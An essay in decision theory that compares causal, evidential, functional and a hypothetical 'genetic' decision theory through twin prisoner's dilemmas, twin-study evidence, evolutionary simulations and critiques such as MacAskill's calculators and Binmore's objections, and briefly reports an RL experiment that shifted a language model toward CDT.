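The reader who brought up the disobedient genetic twin also wonders whether timeless decision theory, FDT's predecessor, can fail in a corresponding way. Its followers can be wrong about whom they are facing. An impostor who talked like an FDT agent and then defected would leave a trusting FDT agent with $0, just as the disobedient twin leaves the GDT agent with $0. But the impostor never belonged to the group that the algorithmic conception counts as one agent, so his victim was wrong about him, not about the conception. The disobedient twin, by contrast, does share the GDT agent's genome.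 The algorithmic conception is protected from counterexamples of this kind, though partly by definition, because it counts anyone who answers the same question differently as running a different procedure.

### How alike the players must be

The first reader asked to what degree two people can count as the same agent, and the answer affects what they should do if they are alike without being exact copies. Let *a* be the probability that your twin cooperates if you cooperate, and *b* the probability that she cooperates if you defect. With the usual payoffs, cooperating has the higher expected value when

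$$
1{,}000{,}000\,a \;>\; 1{,}001{,}000\,b + 1{,}000\,(1-b),
$$

which simplifies to *a* − *b* > 0.001. Your choice needs to shift the probability of her cooperating by only a tenth of a percentage point.

With Axelrod's payoffs, the condition is 3*a* > 5*b* + (1 − *b*), or 3*a* − 4*b* > 1. If the twins match with the same probability *r* whichever act you choose, then *a* = *r* and *b* = 1 − *r*, and you should cooperate if *r* is above 5/7, or about 71%. The threshold for the usual payoffs is 50.05%.

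If *a* and *b* are ordinary conditional probabilities, this is EDT's calculation. It doesn't require any view about what an agent is, and the person in the other room can be as separate from you as you like. Followers of the other theories use the same sum but put different numbers into it:

- **CDT.** The twin's act doesn't depend causally on yours, so *a* = *b*, and cooperating never pays.
- **GDT.** For anyone who shares your genome, *a* = 1 and *b* = 0. For everyone else in a separate room, *a* = *b*.
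- **FDT.** For an exact psychological twin, *a* = 1 and *b* = 0. For someone whose choice doesn't depend on your procedure, *a* = *b*, even if the two of you often choose alike for some other reason.

Records of how real twins play can refute the numbers for GDT, which imply that identical twins never act differently, but not the numbers for CDT. A CDT agent can accept that 90% of cooperators have twins who cooperate and still deny that cooperating would make her own twin any more likely to do so.

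Someone could try to rescue GDT by replacing 1 and 0 with less extreme figures. If genes influenced choices without determining them, *a* might be 0.6 and *b* might be 0.5. This would make the theory more accurate, but it would remove the claim that the twins are one agent. It would leave only an estimate of how strongly a shared genome links two people's choices, which anyone could use, whatever they thought an agent was.

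### Experiments with real twins

When both twins are equally likely to cooperate overall, *a* − *b* equals the correlation between their choices. This makes twin research relevant, since psychologists have long measured how alike identical twins are. They compare them with fraternal twins, who share about half of the genes that vary between people.

In *Cooperation and competition between twins*, Segal and Hershberger (1999) had 59 identical and 37 fraternal twin pairs, aged 10 to 82, play a prisoner's dilemma. They expected more closely related people to cooperate more. Their analyses supported a link between twin type and both how often the pairs cooperated and how well they sustained cooperation.

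This is roughly what a GDT agent would hope for, but other explanations fit it too. Segal and Hershberger followed cooperation over time, and players who meet repeatedly can cooperate simply to encourage their partners to cooperate later. They also examined whether the twins' similarity in IQ and their social closeness could explain the effect. Closeness matters because siblings who care about each other may not be playing a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose the payoffs are Axelrod's and a player values each of her twin's points at a fraction *w* of one of her own. If her twin cooperates, cooperating is worth 3 + 3*w* to her and defecting is worth 5. If her twin defects, cooperating is worth 5*w* and defecting is worth 1 + *w*. When *w* is above two-thirds, cooperating is better in both cases, so even a CDT agent would cooperate.

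Coordination games avoid some of these difficulties, because neither player gains by letting the other down. *Tacit coordination in monozygotic twins, dizygotic twins and virtual twins* compared 53 identical pairs, 85 fraternal pairs and 42 pairs of "virtual twins" (unrelated siblings of the same age), all aged between 7 and 13. The children answered questions individually and while trying to coordinate with their twin without discussion. The identical twins agreed significantly more than either of the other groups.

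So people with the same genes probably do think more alike, and the virtual twins suggest that having a sibling of the same age isn't the whole explanation. But the genetic conception requires identical twins to choose alike every time, not just more often.

Other work suggests that genes have a fairly weak effect on this kind of behaviour. In a trust game, one player decides how much money to hand to a second player, the experimenter multiplies it, and the second player decides how much to give back. David Cesarini and colleagues reported in 2008 that genetic differences influenced both decisions among Swedish and American twins. Van Lange, Vinkhuyzen and Posthuma (2014) studied trust in a twin sample of 1,012 people and titled their paper *Genetic Influences Are Virtually Absent for Trust*. The two findings don't flatly contradict each other, because how people play the game can depend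 on more than how much they trust others in general.

Hiraishi, Shikishima and colleagues (2015), in *Heritability of decisions and outcomes of public goods games*, studied a game closer to the prisoner's dilemma. In a public goods game, each player decides how much to contribute to a fund that benefits the whole group, and does best by letting the others contribute. The twins said how much they would give without knowing what the others had given, and then how much they would give if they knew. The *heritability* of a decision is the share of the differences between people that genetic differences account for. Heritability was relatively small for each type of decision, though greater when the twins knew that others had contributed a lot.

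If genes settled people's choices, as GDT assumes, heritability would be close to 100%. These experiments are therefore good evidence against the assumption, but they may still support what a GDT agent does. With $1,000,000 at stake, a correlation of 0.01 between the twins' choices makes cooperation worth $9,000 more than defection under EDT. An EDT agent who knew her own temperament well would want to know how much correlation remained after accounting for it, which might be zero. If more than 0.001 remained, she and the GDT agent would both cooperate, though only she would have a true belief about her twin.

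### Letting the theories compete

The experiments with twins test what people with the same genes do. Another kind of test gives decision theories to simulated players. Topper (2020), in *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, says that we could argue about which theory makes the most metaphysical sense, or be pragmatic and prefer the one that best maximises utility. He therefore has FDT compete directly with other theories in an evolutionary environment.

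In Topper's prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation gets each player 7 and mutual defection gets each player 4, while a lone defector gets 10 and a lone cooperator gets 1. Two FDT agents who use the same decision function get 7 each, and two CDT agents get 4 each. Topper assumes the players know they are twins. His FDT agent defects against someone with a different decision function, such as a CDT agent.

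These rules give FDT agents an advantage in a mixed population. Suppose players meet at random, a fraction *p* of them follow FDT, and the rest follow CDT. An FDT agent gets 7 when she meets another FDT agent and 4 when she meets a CDT agent, for an average of 4 + 3*p*. A CDT agent always gets 4. If players who earn more have more offspring, and the offspring inherit their parents' theory, FDT will spread even if few players follow it at first.

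The outcome reverses if the players can't tell whom they have met. An FDT agent then has to choose one output for all her opponents. She averages 7*p* + (1 − *p*) = 1 + 6*p* if she cooperates and gets 4 if she defects, so she cooperates when more than half the population follows FDT. But the CDT agents in that population average 10*p* + 4(1 − *p*) = 4 + 6*p*, which is 3 more than the FDT agents get. The FDT agents become rarer until they make up half the population, when they no longer have a reason to cooperate. FDT's success in an evolutionary model therefore depends partly on how well its followers recognise each other.

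Evolution also doesn't automatically separate the algorithmic conception from the genetic one. If players reproduce by cloning and pass on their decision theory with their genes, GDT agents will do just as well as FDT agents who recognise one another. The model would separate the two only if it included clones who have learned to decide differently. Such a clone would get 10 against a trusting GDT agent, who would get 1.

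#### Choosing the problems

One commenter on the critic's argument proposes a broader contest, in which agents following each theory live in a simulated world and repeatedly meet Omega, police officers who offer them prisoner's dilemmas, and drivers who might rescue them from the desert. Another replies that someone has to decide how often each problem comes up and how much is at stake. Unless one theory does at least as well as the others in every problem, those decisions determine the winner. The critic agrees and mentions two problems that would shift the results in opposite directions.

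FDT agents do badly in Schwarz's *Procreation*. A man is deciding whether to have children. He is sure that children would make him miserable, but he would much rather be miserable than not exist. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended remaining childless, the man might never have been born, so FDT recommends having children.

A defender of FDT replies in *The omnizoid—Heighn FDT Debate #3* that the comparison is unfair, because specifying the father's theory punishes people for following FDT and not for what they decide. His opponent, omnizoid, answers that those people could do better by following CDT.

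The argument turns on who the father is. To put numbers on it, suppose that a childless life is worth $100,000, a miserable life with children is worth $50,500 and not existing is worth nothing, and that the son always decides as his father did if they follow the same theory:

| The father follows | CDT son | FDT son |
|---|---|---|
| FDT, for both sons | $100,000 | $50,500 |
| the same theory as his son | $0 | $50,500 |

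In the first version, the CDT son exists because his father followed FDT, and he then makes a choice that would have prevented his birth if his father had made it. In the second, his father followed CDT and never had him. The comparison favours CDT if we hold the father fixed, and FDT if we hold fixed the description "my father decides as I do". The phrase "same procedure" in the twin dilemma is ambiguous in the same way.

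The counterfactual mugging favours FDT, since people who would pay average $4,950 a toss and people who would refuse average nothing. But an FDT agent ends up $49,500 behind a CDT agent each time the first version of Procreation comes up. If the tournament uses that version, FDT agents win only if there are more than ten muggings for each decision about children. This assumes that the organiser counts the tosses that land heads. If she scores only the players whom Omega asks for money, those who pay do $100 worse each time than those who refuse.

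The commenter who raised the question of weights notes that a player who could always tell which problem she was in could use whichever theory wins there. Her "meta-decision theory" would do at least as well as any simpler one, as long as she picked one theory for the whole problem. If she followed FDT until the coin landed tails and then switched to CDT, Omega would foresee the switch and pay her nothing on heads. The commenter thinks the meta-decision theory reveals a flaw in the whole idea, because someone who knows in advance what will happen has nothing left to decide.

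The critic concedes that FDT agents might well end such a tournament with more money than updateless CDT agents. But he says this would be because the algorithmic conception is arguably more accurate, since it correctly implies that an agent and her twin will make the same choice. He would rather debate that accuracy directly. His answer is fair as far as the tournament goes, but a CDT agent can predict her twin's choice just as well. The advantage he sees in the algorithmic conception must therefore lie in what it implies about the choices an agent doesn't make.

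#### Training a language model on twin dilemmas

The scoring method can favour a theory even if everyone plays the same game. In August 2026, *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* reported an experiment with Kimi K2.6, a language model from Moonshot AI. The researchers told the model that it was playing against a copy of itself with the same prompt. Each player got 1 point for mutual cooperation and 0 for mutual defection, while a lone defector gained 2 and a lone cooperator lost 1. They trained the model with reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat responses that score well.

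The training sampled 16 responses to each prompt and graded each one by its average score against the other 15. If *k* of the 16 cooperate, a cooperator's grade is (2*k* − 17)/15 and a defector's is 2*k*/15, so defectors score 17/15 of a point higher whatever *k* is. Since the training rewarded responses for beating their group's average, it reinforced defection.

After training, the model was 3.4 times as likely to name CDT as the correct decision theory. On a set of 130 questions about Newcomb-like problems, 24 of its answers changed from agreeing only with EDT to agreeing only with CDT, and 2 changed the other way. The researchers stress that they simplified the set-up to observe the effect with few resources, and they don't know how large it would be in the training of commercial models.

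A CDT agent holds the other player's act fixed while she compares her own options, and this grading method treats the other 15 responses in much the same way. But the group's average grade is *k*/16, which rises with each response that cooperates. If the researchers had rewarded groups for outscoring other groups, the same game and payoffs would have reinforced cooperation.

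## Whether sameness of algorithm is less arbitrary than sameness of genes

In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Levinstein and Soares argue for cooperating with your twin on the grounds that you control your own algorithm, and therefore your twin's too, because it is the same algorithm. A laboratory can check whether two people have the same genome, but nobody has a comparable test for whether two people, or a person and a machine, run the same decision procedure. If people can count two procedures as the same or different as they please, the algorithmic conception is open to the critic's complaint about the genetic one. A defender could decide who ought to cooperate and then declare that their procedures match.

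### The foreign calculator

Yudkowsky and Soares explain subjunctive dependence with two calculators that compute the same sum. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill replaces one of them with a foreign calculator that is identical except that it puts a minus sign on positive results and leaves it off negative ones. For 6288 + 1048, the ordinary calculator shows 7336 and the foreign one shows −7336.

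MacAskill compares an ordinary calculator with a foreign one that shows a minus sign wherever ours shows none, and none wherever ours shows one. If the minus sign means the same thing abroad as it does here, the foreign calculator works out the sum and then reverses its sign, so the two run different algorithms. If people there use the sign to mark positive numbers instead, the two run the same algorithm and differ only in notation. MacAskill thinks there is no deeper fact about which algorithm a calculator is "really" running. The same goes for a predictor who simulates an FDT agent in Newcomb's problem. Whether the simulation runs her algorithm depends on how we interpret its outputs, and she should take one box if it does and both if it doesn't.

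The example is less damaging than it looks, because the choice of notation doesn't change what appears on the screens. On either interpretation, someone who sees 7336 on the ordinary calculator can infer that the foreign one shows −7336. So an FDT agent could ask how the outputs of one algorithm vary with the outputs of the other, instead of asking whether the two algorithms are the same. MacAskill expects this reply and believes that any account of such dependence will face the same problem. He is right that the reply is incomplete. An FDT agent has to distinguish dependence from mere correlation, and being able to infer one output from the other isn't enough, since an EDT agent makes the same inferences.

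### Rocks, walls and the US economy

Philosophers of mind have argued about a more extreme version of this problem since the 1980s, because many of them think that having a mind means running the right program. In *Representation and Reality* (1988), Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary physical object runs every program of a certain simple kind. For example, a rock lying in the sun passes through a series of slightly different physical states. If we label its states at the first, third and fifth moments "A" and its states at the second and fourth "B", the rock has run a program that alternates between A and B. John Searle claimed in 1992 that the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar, since some pattern of moving molecules in it had the right structure.

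David Chalmers replied in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996) that this matching covers only what the rock happened to do. An object that runs a program must also be disposed to behave correctly in states it never entered and on inputs it never received. But an object containing a clock and a dial could still pass this test for any program that takes no input, so Chalmers added a condition for programs whose states have several parts. Each part must correspond to a separate part of the object, and the object's parts must affect one another as the program specifies. A program with 20 on-off components has over a million possible states, and the object must behave correctly from every one of them, which no rock or wall does by accident.

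Chalmers's conditions make the algorithmic conception much harder to stretch, but the foreign calculator meets them on both readings, so they don't decide between the two. They are more useful against another of MacAskill's worries. He points out that on most accounts of computation, a single physical process runs a great many algorithms at once. If some process in the US economy happened to share the structure of FDT's algorithm, an FDT agent who imagined the algorithm giving a different output would also have to imagine a different economy. That could change which box she takes, although the economy is clearly irrelevant to her choice.

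A person's way of deciding is so complicated that it would take an enormous coincidence for the economy to match it. The economy would need to contain something close to a simulation of her brain. If it did, a defender of FDT could accept that her choice bears on the economy, just as it bears on what a simulating predictor does.

### Supposing a different output

Even if two procedures are clearly the same, an FDT agent needs to know what else would differ if their output did. Yudkowsky and Soares take the graph of these dependencies as given, so whoever sets up an example decides which other people's acts depend on the agent's procedure.

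In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz doubts that anyone knows how to draw such a graph. When mathematicians suppose something false, they accept whatever follows. For example, they suppose that there is a largest prime, derive a contradiction, and conclude that there isn't one. If an FDT agent reasoned this way about an output her procedure doesn't give, she could derive that the opaque box is empty, that it holds a million, and that it contains a round square.

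Yudkowsky and Soares call the difficulty technical rather than philosophical. They note that mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false, even though either the conjecture or its negation is impossible. The comparison fairly describes an agent who hasn't yet worked out what her procedure will output, but it is less helpful once she has.

jessicata (2026), in *A cat-belling problem for FDT*, argues that the problem is philosophical after all, and that the counterfactuals FDT needs don't exist. The argument uses a mathematical theory that can prove what any program returns, provided that the program does return something. If a program returns *defect*, the theory proves it. Adding the assumption that the program returns *cooperate* then produces a contradiction, from which everything follows.

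Schwarz asks why the agent should suppose anything impossible when she could suppose "I am the kind of agent who chooses *A* in this problem", which is possible. This would also change whose acts vary with hers. If she supposes that FDT outputs *A*, then every FDT agent who ever faced the problem does *A*, including the father in Procreation. If she supposes only that she is the kind of agent who chooses *A*, then a predictor who studied her will have predicted *A*, but her father and a psychological twin who came to reason like her by coincidence presumably choose as they did before. The boundaries of the agent therefore depend on which supposition she makes, and Schwarz complains that Yudkowsky and Soares don't explain their choice.

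### Twins who approximate the same procedure

The critic who invented GDT doubts that FDT agents will cooperate if they are merely similar. In *FDT defects in a realistic Twin Prisoners' Dilemma*, he argues that real agents can't carry out FDT's calculations exactly, so they estimate probabilities, sample a few possibilities and rely on rules of thumb. Two agents with the same ideal will almost certainly simplify it in different ways.

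The critic draws the ideal procedure as one node in a graph, with arrows to two nodes that represent the two agents' approximations of it. Each approximation has an arrow to that agent's act. An FDT agent intervenes on the output of the procedure she actually runs, which is her own approximation. This cuts the arrow from the ideal to her approximation, so the other agent's act stays the same whatever she does. She therefore defects, as a CDT agent would.

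She would cooperate if she conditioned on her output instead of intervening on it. Suppose she initially considers the ideal equally likely to recommend either act, and each approximation independently agrees with it 90% of the time. Her twin then cooperates with probability 0.82 if she cooperates and 0.18 if she defects. With the usual payoffs, she expects $820,000 from cooperating and $181,000 from defecting. If she intervenes, she uses 0.5 as the probability that her twin cooperates in both cases, so she defects for the extra $1,000.

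The critic compares this with an unusual version of the physical conception, on which two bodies count as one agent if they are physically identical in everything but location. Two perfect copies who followed CDT would then cooperate. But if the walls of one room were a slightly different colour, the copies would no longer be identical and would defect. He doubts that anyone would count their cooperation in CDT's favour, and he thinks cooperation between FDT agents is fragile in the same way. The algorithmic conception is somewhat more tolerant, because it ignores what the agents are made of. (Exact sameness would be awkward for GDT too, since even identical twins usually differ by a few mutations.)

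Yudkowsky and Soares say that a flawed model of the agent weakens the dependence without eliminating it, as does the chance that a cosmic ray will make one of two calculators show the wrong sum. But a cosmic ray interferes with a machine that is computing the right function, whereas the critic's agents compute different functions. Levinstein and Soares write that the twin may run "a close approximation of" the agent's algorithm, but the critic finds no explanation of why that would be enough.

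He considers the reply that two agents might happen to use the same approximation, and rejects it because there are so many to choose from. His argument is stronger for ordinary dilemmas than for the one in the FDT paper. With $1,000,000 at stake, as in that paper, an FDT agent should cooperate if she thinks the chance that her twin uses the same approximation is more than one in a thousand. With Axelrod's payoffs, that chance must exceed a threshold between a third and a half, depending on what she expects a twin with a different approximation to do.

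Another reply is that agents might follow the ideal exactly in simple problems and approximate it only in hard ones. The critic answers that they would all have to draw that line in exactly the same place, because he treats a procedure as a complete table of answers to every possible problem, so one different entry makes it a different procedure. That seems stricter than the published formula, in which the agent intervenes on her procedure's output for one set of inputs. But those inputs include all her beliefs, and no two people share all their beliefs, so a strict reading of the formula is fragile too.

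A commenter objects that the critic takes the rules about nodes too seriously. The commenter argues that people add such nodes to a model of the world to predict what will happen when they decide, and that different people may reasonably draw them differently. An agent could then put her intervention further up, on the ideal that both twins are trying to follow, and cooperate. The critic doubts that she would keep cooperating. An agent who imagines herself as the ideal, facing a twin who does the same, may conclude that her twin will cooperate anyway and that she can safely defect. Even if the move does work, she defects if she intervenes on her own approximation and cooperates if she intervenes on the ideal, although the twins are the same either way. Unless she has a reason other than wanting to cooperate for choosing where to intervene, she is doing what the critic accused GDT's inventor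 of doing.

### Copies in different roles

Exact copies can also count as separate agents under the published formula. *FDT Does Not Endorse Itself in Asymmetric Games* describes a prisoner's dilemma in which someone clones a deterministic agent and tells one copy that she is the guard and the other that she is the inmate. The guard always gets 1 more than an inmate in the same position would:

| | Guard cooperates | Guard defects |
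|---|---|---|
| **Inmate cooperates** | inmate 3, guard 4 | inmate −5, guard 6 |
| **Inmate defects** | inmate 5, guard −4 | inmate −1, guard 0 |

The copies have observed different things. An FDT agent who learns that she is the guard intervenes on her procedure's output *for a guard*. Its output for an inmate is a separate variable, since a consistent procedure could output one act for guards and another for inmates. So she treats the inmate's act as fixed and defects. The inmate does the same, and they get 0 and −1, whereas they would have got 4 and 3 by cooperating.

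Very small differences can cause this. In *FDT and the sacrificial volunteer's dilemma*, loops (2026) imagines 1,000 identical agents who can each pay $1 to volunteer. If anyone volunteers, everyone who didn't gets $1,000,000. If the agents all see the same thing, they either all volunteer and lose $1 each or all hold back and get nothing, so they hold back. But loops believes that FDT agents who choose single acts would treat one another's decisions as independent if each agent had a different serial number, even though the numbers didn't affect the payoffs. If so, painting "1" on one twin's door and "2" on the other's would make psychological twins defect in the original dilemma.

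Yudkowsky and Soares's preferred version of FDT, in which the agent chooses a whole policy instead of a single act, avoids this problem. In the guard's and inmate's dilemma, cooperating in both roles averages 3.5, cooperating in either one alone averages 0.5, and defecting in both averages −0.5, so the agent cooperates in both. In the numbered volunteer's dilemma, the best policies have exactly one agent volunteer. They are worth about $999,000 on average to someone who doesn't yet know her number, though the agent whose number makes her volunteer pays $1 and gets nothing. A commenter on *FDT Does Not Endorse Itself in Asymmetric Games* pointed out the policy version, and its writer accepted that it solves the problem.

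This answers, for one kind of case, Schwarz's question of whether we hold FDT's output in one problem fixed when we make the impossible supposition that its output in another is different. An agent who chooses acts holds it fixed, while one who chooses policies lets the outputs for guard and inmate change together. Schwarz warned that if nothing is held fixed, an FDT agent may choose an act because of the benefits of some other act in some other problem. The volunteer with the unlucky number is close to an example, since she pays so that copies of her can do well by not paying.

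The argument for policies in this exchange is also an argument from results. Its defenders reject the act-based version because someone who knew she was about to enter the game would rather be an agent who gets 4 or 3 than one who gets 0 or −1. To raise the players' earnings, they switch from a conception on which the copies count as separate to one on which the copies count as the same. There may be independent reasons to think that an agent chooses a whole policy, but the reason offered here is higher earnings.

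### Pragmatic FDT

A variant from July 2026, *pragmatic FDT*, gives up on finding out when two algorithms are really the same. Its author, a decision theorist sympathetic to FDT, replaces the question with whether anyone can construct a translation between them. Let *f* be the function that takes the agent from inputs to outputs, and let *g* be the corresponding function for some other process. A translation φ pairs the inputs of *f* with the inputs of *g*, and likewise the outputs. It succeeds if

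$$
g = \phi \circ f \circ \phi^{-1}
$$

You can find out what *g* does with an input by translating the input into the agent's terms, seeing what she does, and translating the result back. For MacAskill's calculators, φ leaves the inputs unchanged and reverses the sign of the outputs. This translation works whatever the minus sign means to the people who built the foreign calculator.

The translation can be partial and coarse. Psychological twins may match in every thought, but "we both cooperate or we both defect" is all that either needs to know. The agent then decides in four steps:

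1. **Baseline.** She works out what a CDT agent would do and how much she would expect to get by doing it.
2. **Search.** She looks for translations, likely to be correct, between her own decision process and other parts of the world.
3. **Evaluate.** For each one, she finds the way of responding to inputs that would be best if the other process responded correspondingly. She weights this result by the probability that the translation is correct. For the remaining probability, she assumes that the world behaves as in the baseline.
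4. **Adopt or default.** A translation is *exploitable* if its best result beats the baseline. She acts on the exploitable translation with the highest expected utility, and if there are none she does what a CDT agent would do.

In the twin dilemma, suppose that her baseline has her twin defecting, so defecting gets her $1,000. If she thinks the translation is correct with probability *p*, cooperating has an expected value of $1,000,000*p*, so she cooperates when *p* is above 0.001. This makes her much less fragile than the critic's FDT agents, because she needs only a reasonable chance that someone's choice in this dilemma corresponds to hers, not a twin who runs exactly her procedure.

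She judges that chance by the ordinary methods for deciding whether two processes compute the same thing. An exact copy or a faithful simulation is the easiest case. Two sorting programs may work quite differently inside and still return the same lists. If she can't see inside a process, she can feed it many different inputs and try hard to find one for which its output differs from hers.

#### Predictors who read genes

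Suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem looks only for a gene whose carriers take both boxes 99.9% of the time. A pragmatic FDT agent would need a translation between her decision and her gene. The author says nobody could construct or validate one, because we would have to see her gene change with her decision. So she takes both boxes and hopes she has the right gene.

This test holds the gene to a stricter standard than the twin. If a coin toss makes one psychological twin change her mind, the other twin doesn't change hers either. A fairer test would change the problem rather than the decision. If the $1,000,000 is moved to the other box, or defection is made to pay less than cooperation, a faithful simulation's answer will change whenever the agent's does, but her gene will stay the same. That is a real difference between the simulation and the gene, and we can identify it without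 comparing winnings.

There is good reason to consider the algorithmic conception of agency less arbitrary than the genetic one. Two people with identical genomes can choose differently as soon as the problem changes, whereas a match between decision procedures has to hold across problems. Sameness of genome is easier to establish, but in a prisoner's dilemma it is a weaker guide to what the other player will choose. Some identical twins would also count as the same under the algorithmic conception if they kept choosing alike, but because of how they decide rather than because of their genes.

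Coarse translations leave some freedom in deciding what counts as the same algorithm. If you translate heads as cooperation, a single choice to cooperate or defect matches half of all the coin tosses in history. Comparing choices across different problems rules out the coins, but someone still has to decide which problems to try and how many mismatches to tolerate.

#### Where the choice switches

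MacAskill objects that FDT agents' choices must change abruptly at some arbitrary point. Suppose that some physical condition makes people take one box and also puts money in the opaque box, without anyone predicting anything. FDT agents treat this as a mere correlation and take both boxes. Suppose instead that another person notices the condition and fills the box for likely one-boxers. This person counts as a predictor, so FDT agents presumably take one box. We can imagine a long series of cases between these two, in which the person understands less and less of what he is doing. MacAskill finds it implausible that a tiny change between one case and the next should reverse the right choice.

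The author of pragmatic FDT replies that the choice really should switch, and more than once:

| The predictor relies on | A pragmatic FDT agent takes |
|---|---|
| nationality, because Scots tend to one-box and the English to two-box | both boxes |
| a perceptive person's gut feeling about her | usually both boxes |
| a simulation that she can't distinguish from reality | one box |
| a simulation that she can distinguish from reality | one box if she is simulated, both if she is real |

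The second row doesn't fit well with the four steps. If the opaque box is empty in the baseline, taking only that box is worth $1,000,000*p*, and she should do it whenever she thinks there is more than one chance in a thousand that the prediction corresponds to her decision. A perceptive person should usually predict well enough for that. But the weighting does weaken MacAskill's objection considerably. As *p* rises, the value of one-boxing rises smoothly and only the choice switches abruptly, as with any bet that is worth taking at slightly better odds but not at slightly worse ones.

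#### Whether exploitability brings winnings back in

A pragmatic FDT agent ignores translations that she can't profit from. The author uses this to dismiss the matching process in the US economy, since nobody has proposed a way for one person's brain to exploit it. Someone who accepts the critic's argument may see this as another way of choosing a conception of agency by how much it wins.

For the most part it isn't. Whether a translation is correct, and how likely that is, doesn't depend on the payoffs. The agent uses the payoffs afterwards, when she decides what to do, as anyone who maximises expected utility does. She loses nothing by ignoring a translation that makes no difference to her choice. For example, if two copies play a game in which a CDT agent would already choose what is best for both, it doesn't matter whether they regard themselves as one agent.

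The trouble comes from translations that are correct but unwelcome. Suppose an agent can press a button, which costs her $1, and a copy of her faces the same choice inside one of two machines. She doesn't know which machine it is in. If the copy presses, there is a 0.1 probability that its machine pays her $100 and a 0.9 probability that its machine fines her $50. On the baseline, the copy doesn't press, and the agent shouldn't either.

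The translation between her and the generous machine is exploitable, because pressing is worth 0.1 × $100 − $1 = $9. The translation between her and the other machine isn't exploitable, because her best option there is not to press, which gets her no more than the baseline. If she follows the four steps literally, she ignores this second translation because it offers her no gain, even though it is the more likely one, and she presses. But averaged over both possibilities, pressing is worth $10 − $45 − $1, a loss of $36.

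A pragmatic FDT agent could avoid this by averaging over all the translations she considers possible, whether or not she likes what they imply, and then choosing the best response. Exploitability would then no longer be a separate condition. The author seems reluctant to go that far. When others try to use such a correspondence to extort money from the agent, she is supposed to ignore it and fall back on CDT. But if the correspondence is correct, she needs a reason to ignore it other than that she would do better if it were incorrect.

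### Different programs that cooperate

The proposal for pragmatic FDT refers to a branch of game theory in which players cooperate without anyone having to decide whether they run the same algorithm. In a *program equilibrium*, which Moshe Tennenholtz defined in 2004, each player submits a computer program that can read the other player's program before choosing. One of the simplest such programs cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Two copies of it cooperate, but a single extra space in one of them would make both defect.

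In 2014 Mihály Bárász and colleagues, including Yudkowsky, removed this weakness with programs that look for proofs. Each program searches for a proof that the other will cooperate with it, cooperates if it finds one, and otherwise defects. Two such programs can cooperate even if they are written differently. If there were a proof that both cooperate, each program would find it and cooperate. The programs' proof system can therefore prove that if "both cooperate" is provable, then it is true. According to Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, a system that can prove this about a claim can also prove the claim itself. So a proof that both cooperate exists, and both programs find it. Andrew Critch later extended the result to programs with limited computing power.

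These programs are less fragile than the critic's FDT agents, and there is a definite fact about whether each will cooperate with the other. But they don't support the algorithmic conception in particular. If your opponent has submitted a program that searches for proofs, submitting one yourself gets you $1,000,000, while submitting one that always defects gets you $1,000. You can't get $1,001,000, because your opponent's program cooperates only if it can prove that yours will. Since that program reads yours before it cooperates or defects, your submission causes what it does. A CDT agent would therefore submit a program that searches for proofs, even if it regarded the two players as separate agents.

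## Whether redrawing the agent changes the problem

Even two causalists will cooperate if they can submit programs that read each other, but they may then be playing a different game. The economist Ken Binmore illustrates this in *Game Theory* (2007) with the Film Star Game. Each player publicly commits herself to one of two characters. JOHN always defects. CLINT cooperates if the other player has also chosen CLINT, and otherwise defects. With the usual payoffs, two CLINTs get $1,000,000 each and any other pair gets $1,000 each, so a player never gets less by choosing CLINT. Binmore agrees that rational players would choose it, but says we learn nothing from this about the prisoner's dilemma, where nobody can make such a commitment.

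The critic who invented GDT similarly says that the twins' dilemma becomes a different problem when we treat the two as one agent in two rooms. But the twins, unlike the film stars, haven't gained any new options. Whether their problem has changed depends on what makes two problems the same.

### Two criteria of sameness

On a *physical criterion*, two descriptions describe the same problem if they agree about the rooms, the people in them, what those people know, and how much each person receives for every combination of buttons they might press. It doesn't matter how anyone groups the people into agents.

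A *player criterion* also requires the two descriptions to agree about who the players are and what options each one has. Game theorists usually think this way, defining a game by its players, the strategies open to each, and the payoffs for every combination of strategies. If you remove a player, you have a different game, even if nothing in the rooms has physically changed.

The critic's claim depends on the player criterion. By the physical criterion, twins who start to think of themselves as one agent are still in the same dilemma, and an observer can compare their earnings with anyone else's. The CDT agent and the FDT agent face different people in the other room, but someone who thinks this is unfair can object without saying what an agent is.

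The player criterion works well in game theory but is awkward for comparing decision theories. Suppose a causalist tells the woman in the left-hand room to defect, and a defender of FDT tells her to cooperate. She has only one pair of buttons, so she can't do both. If the advisers were discussing different problems, their advice wouldn't conflict, just as advice about chess doesn't conflict with advice about draughts.

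The player criterion would also protect bad theories from criticism. A GDT agent who gets nothing because her identical twin defected could say that the CDT agent who got $1,000 against the same opponent was solving a different problem.

Lewis, in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, uses a much looser standard than either of these. He considers the two puzzles "one and the same problem", although one has two prisoners and the other has a player, a predictor and some boxes. He describes the prisoner's dilemma as two Newcomb problems side by side. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* entry explains that a prisoner who cooperates in effect puts $1,000,000 in the other prisoner's opaque box. It also cites Susan Hurley and José Luis Bermúdez, who argue that the puzzles differ significantly. But if Lewis is right, two problems can have different numbers of players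 and still raise the same question about how to choose.

So the critic's claim that redrawing the agent changes the problem is weak. His objection to GDT doesn't need it, because he also complains that nobody has argued for the genetic conception, and that complaint doesn't depend on any criterion for when two problems are the same.

### Binmore on the twins

Binmore has a related criticism of the argument for cooperating with a twin. He set it out at length in *Playing Fair* (1994), where he discusses the "paradox of the twins", and more briefly in *Game Theory*, where he calls the argument a fallacy. The argument goes like this:

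1. Two rational people who face the same problem will choose the same act.
2. So Alice and Bob will either both cooperate or both defect.
3. Alice prefers mutual cooperation to mutual defection, so she should cooperate.

Binmore replies that Alice and Bob choose independently in a prisoner's dilemma, so there are four possible outcomes. Crossing out the two in which they act differently leaves a game in which a single player chooses between $1,000,000 and $1,000. Cooperation is obviously right in that game, but he calls this "a correct analysis of the wrong game".

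He also objects to the assumption that Bob will match Alice whatever she does. Bob is supposed to be rational, and only one of his two acts can be rational. If that act is defection, Bob will defect even if Alice makes a mistake and cooperates. Binmore thinks it doesn't help to assume only that they will probably match, because any correlation means they aren't choosing independently and so aren't playing the prisoner's dilemma.

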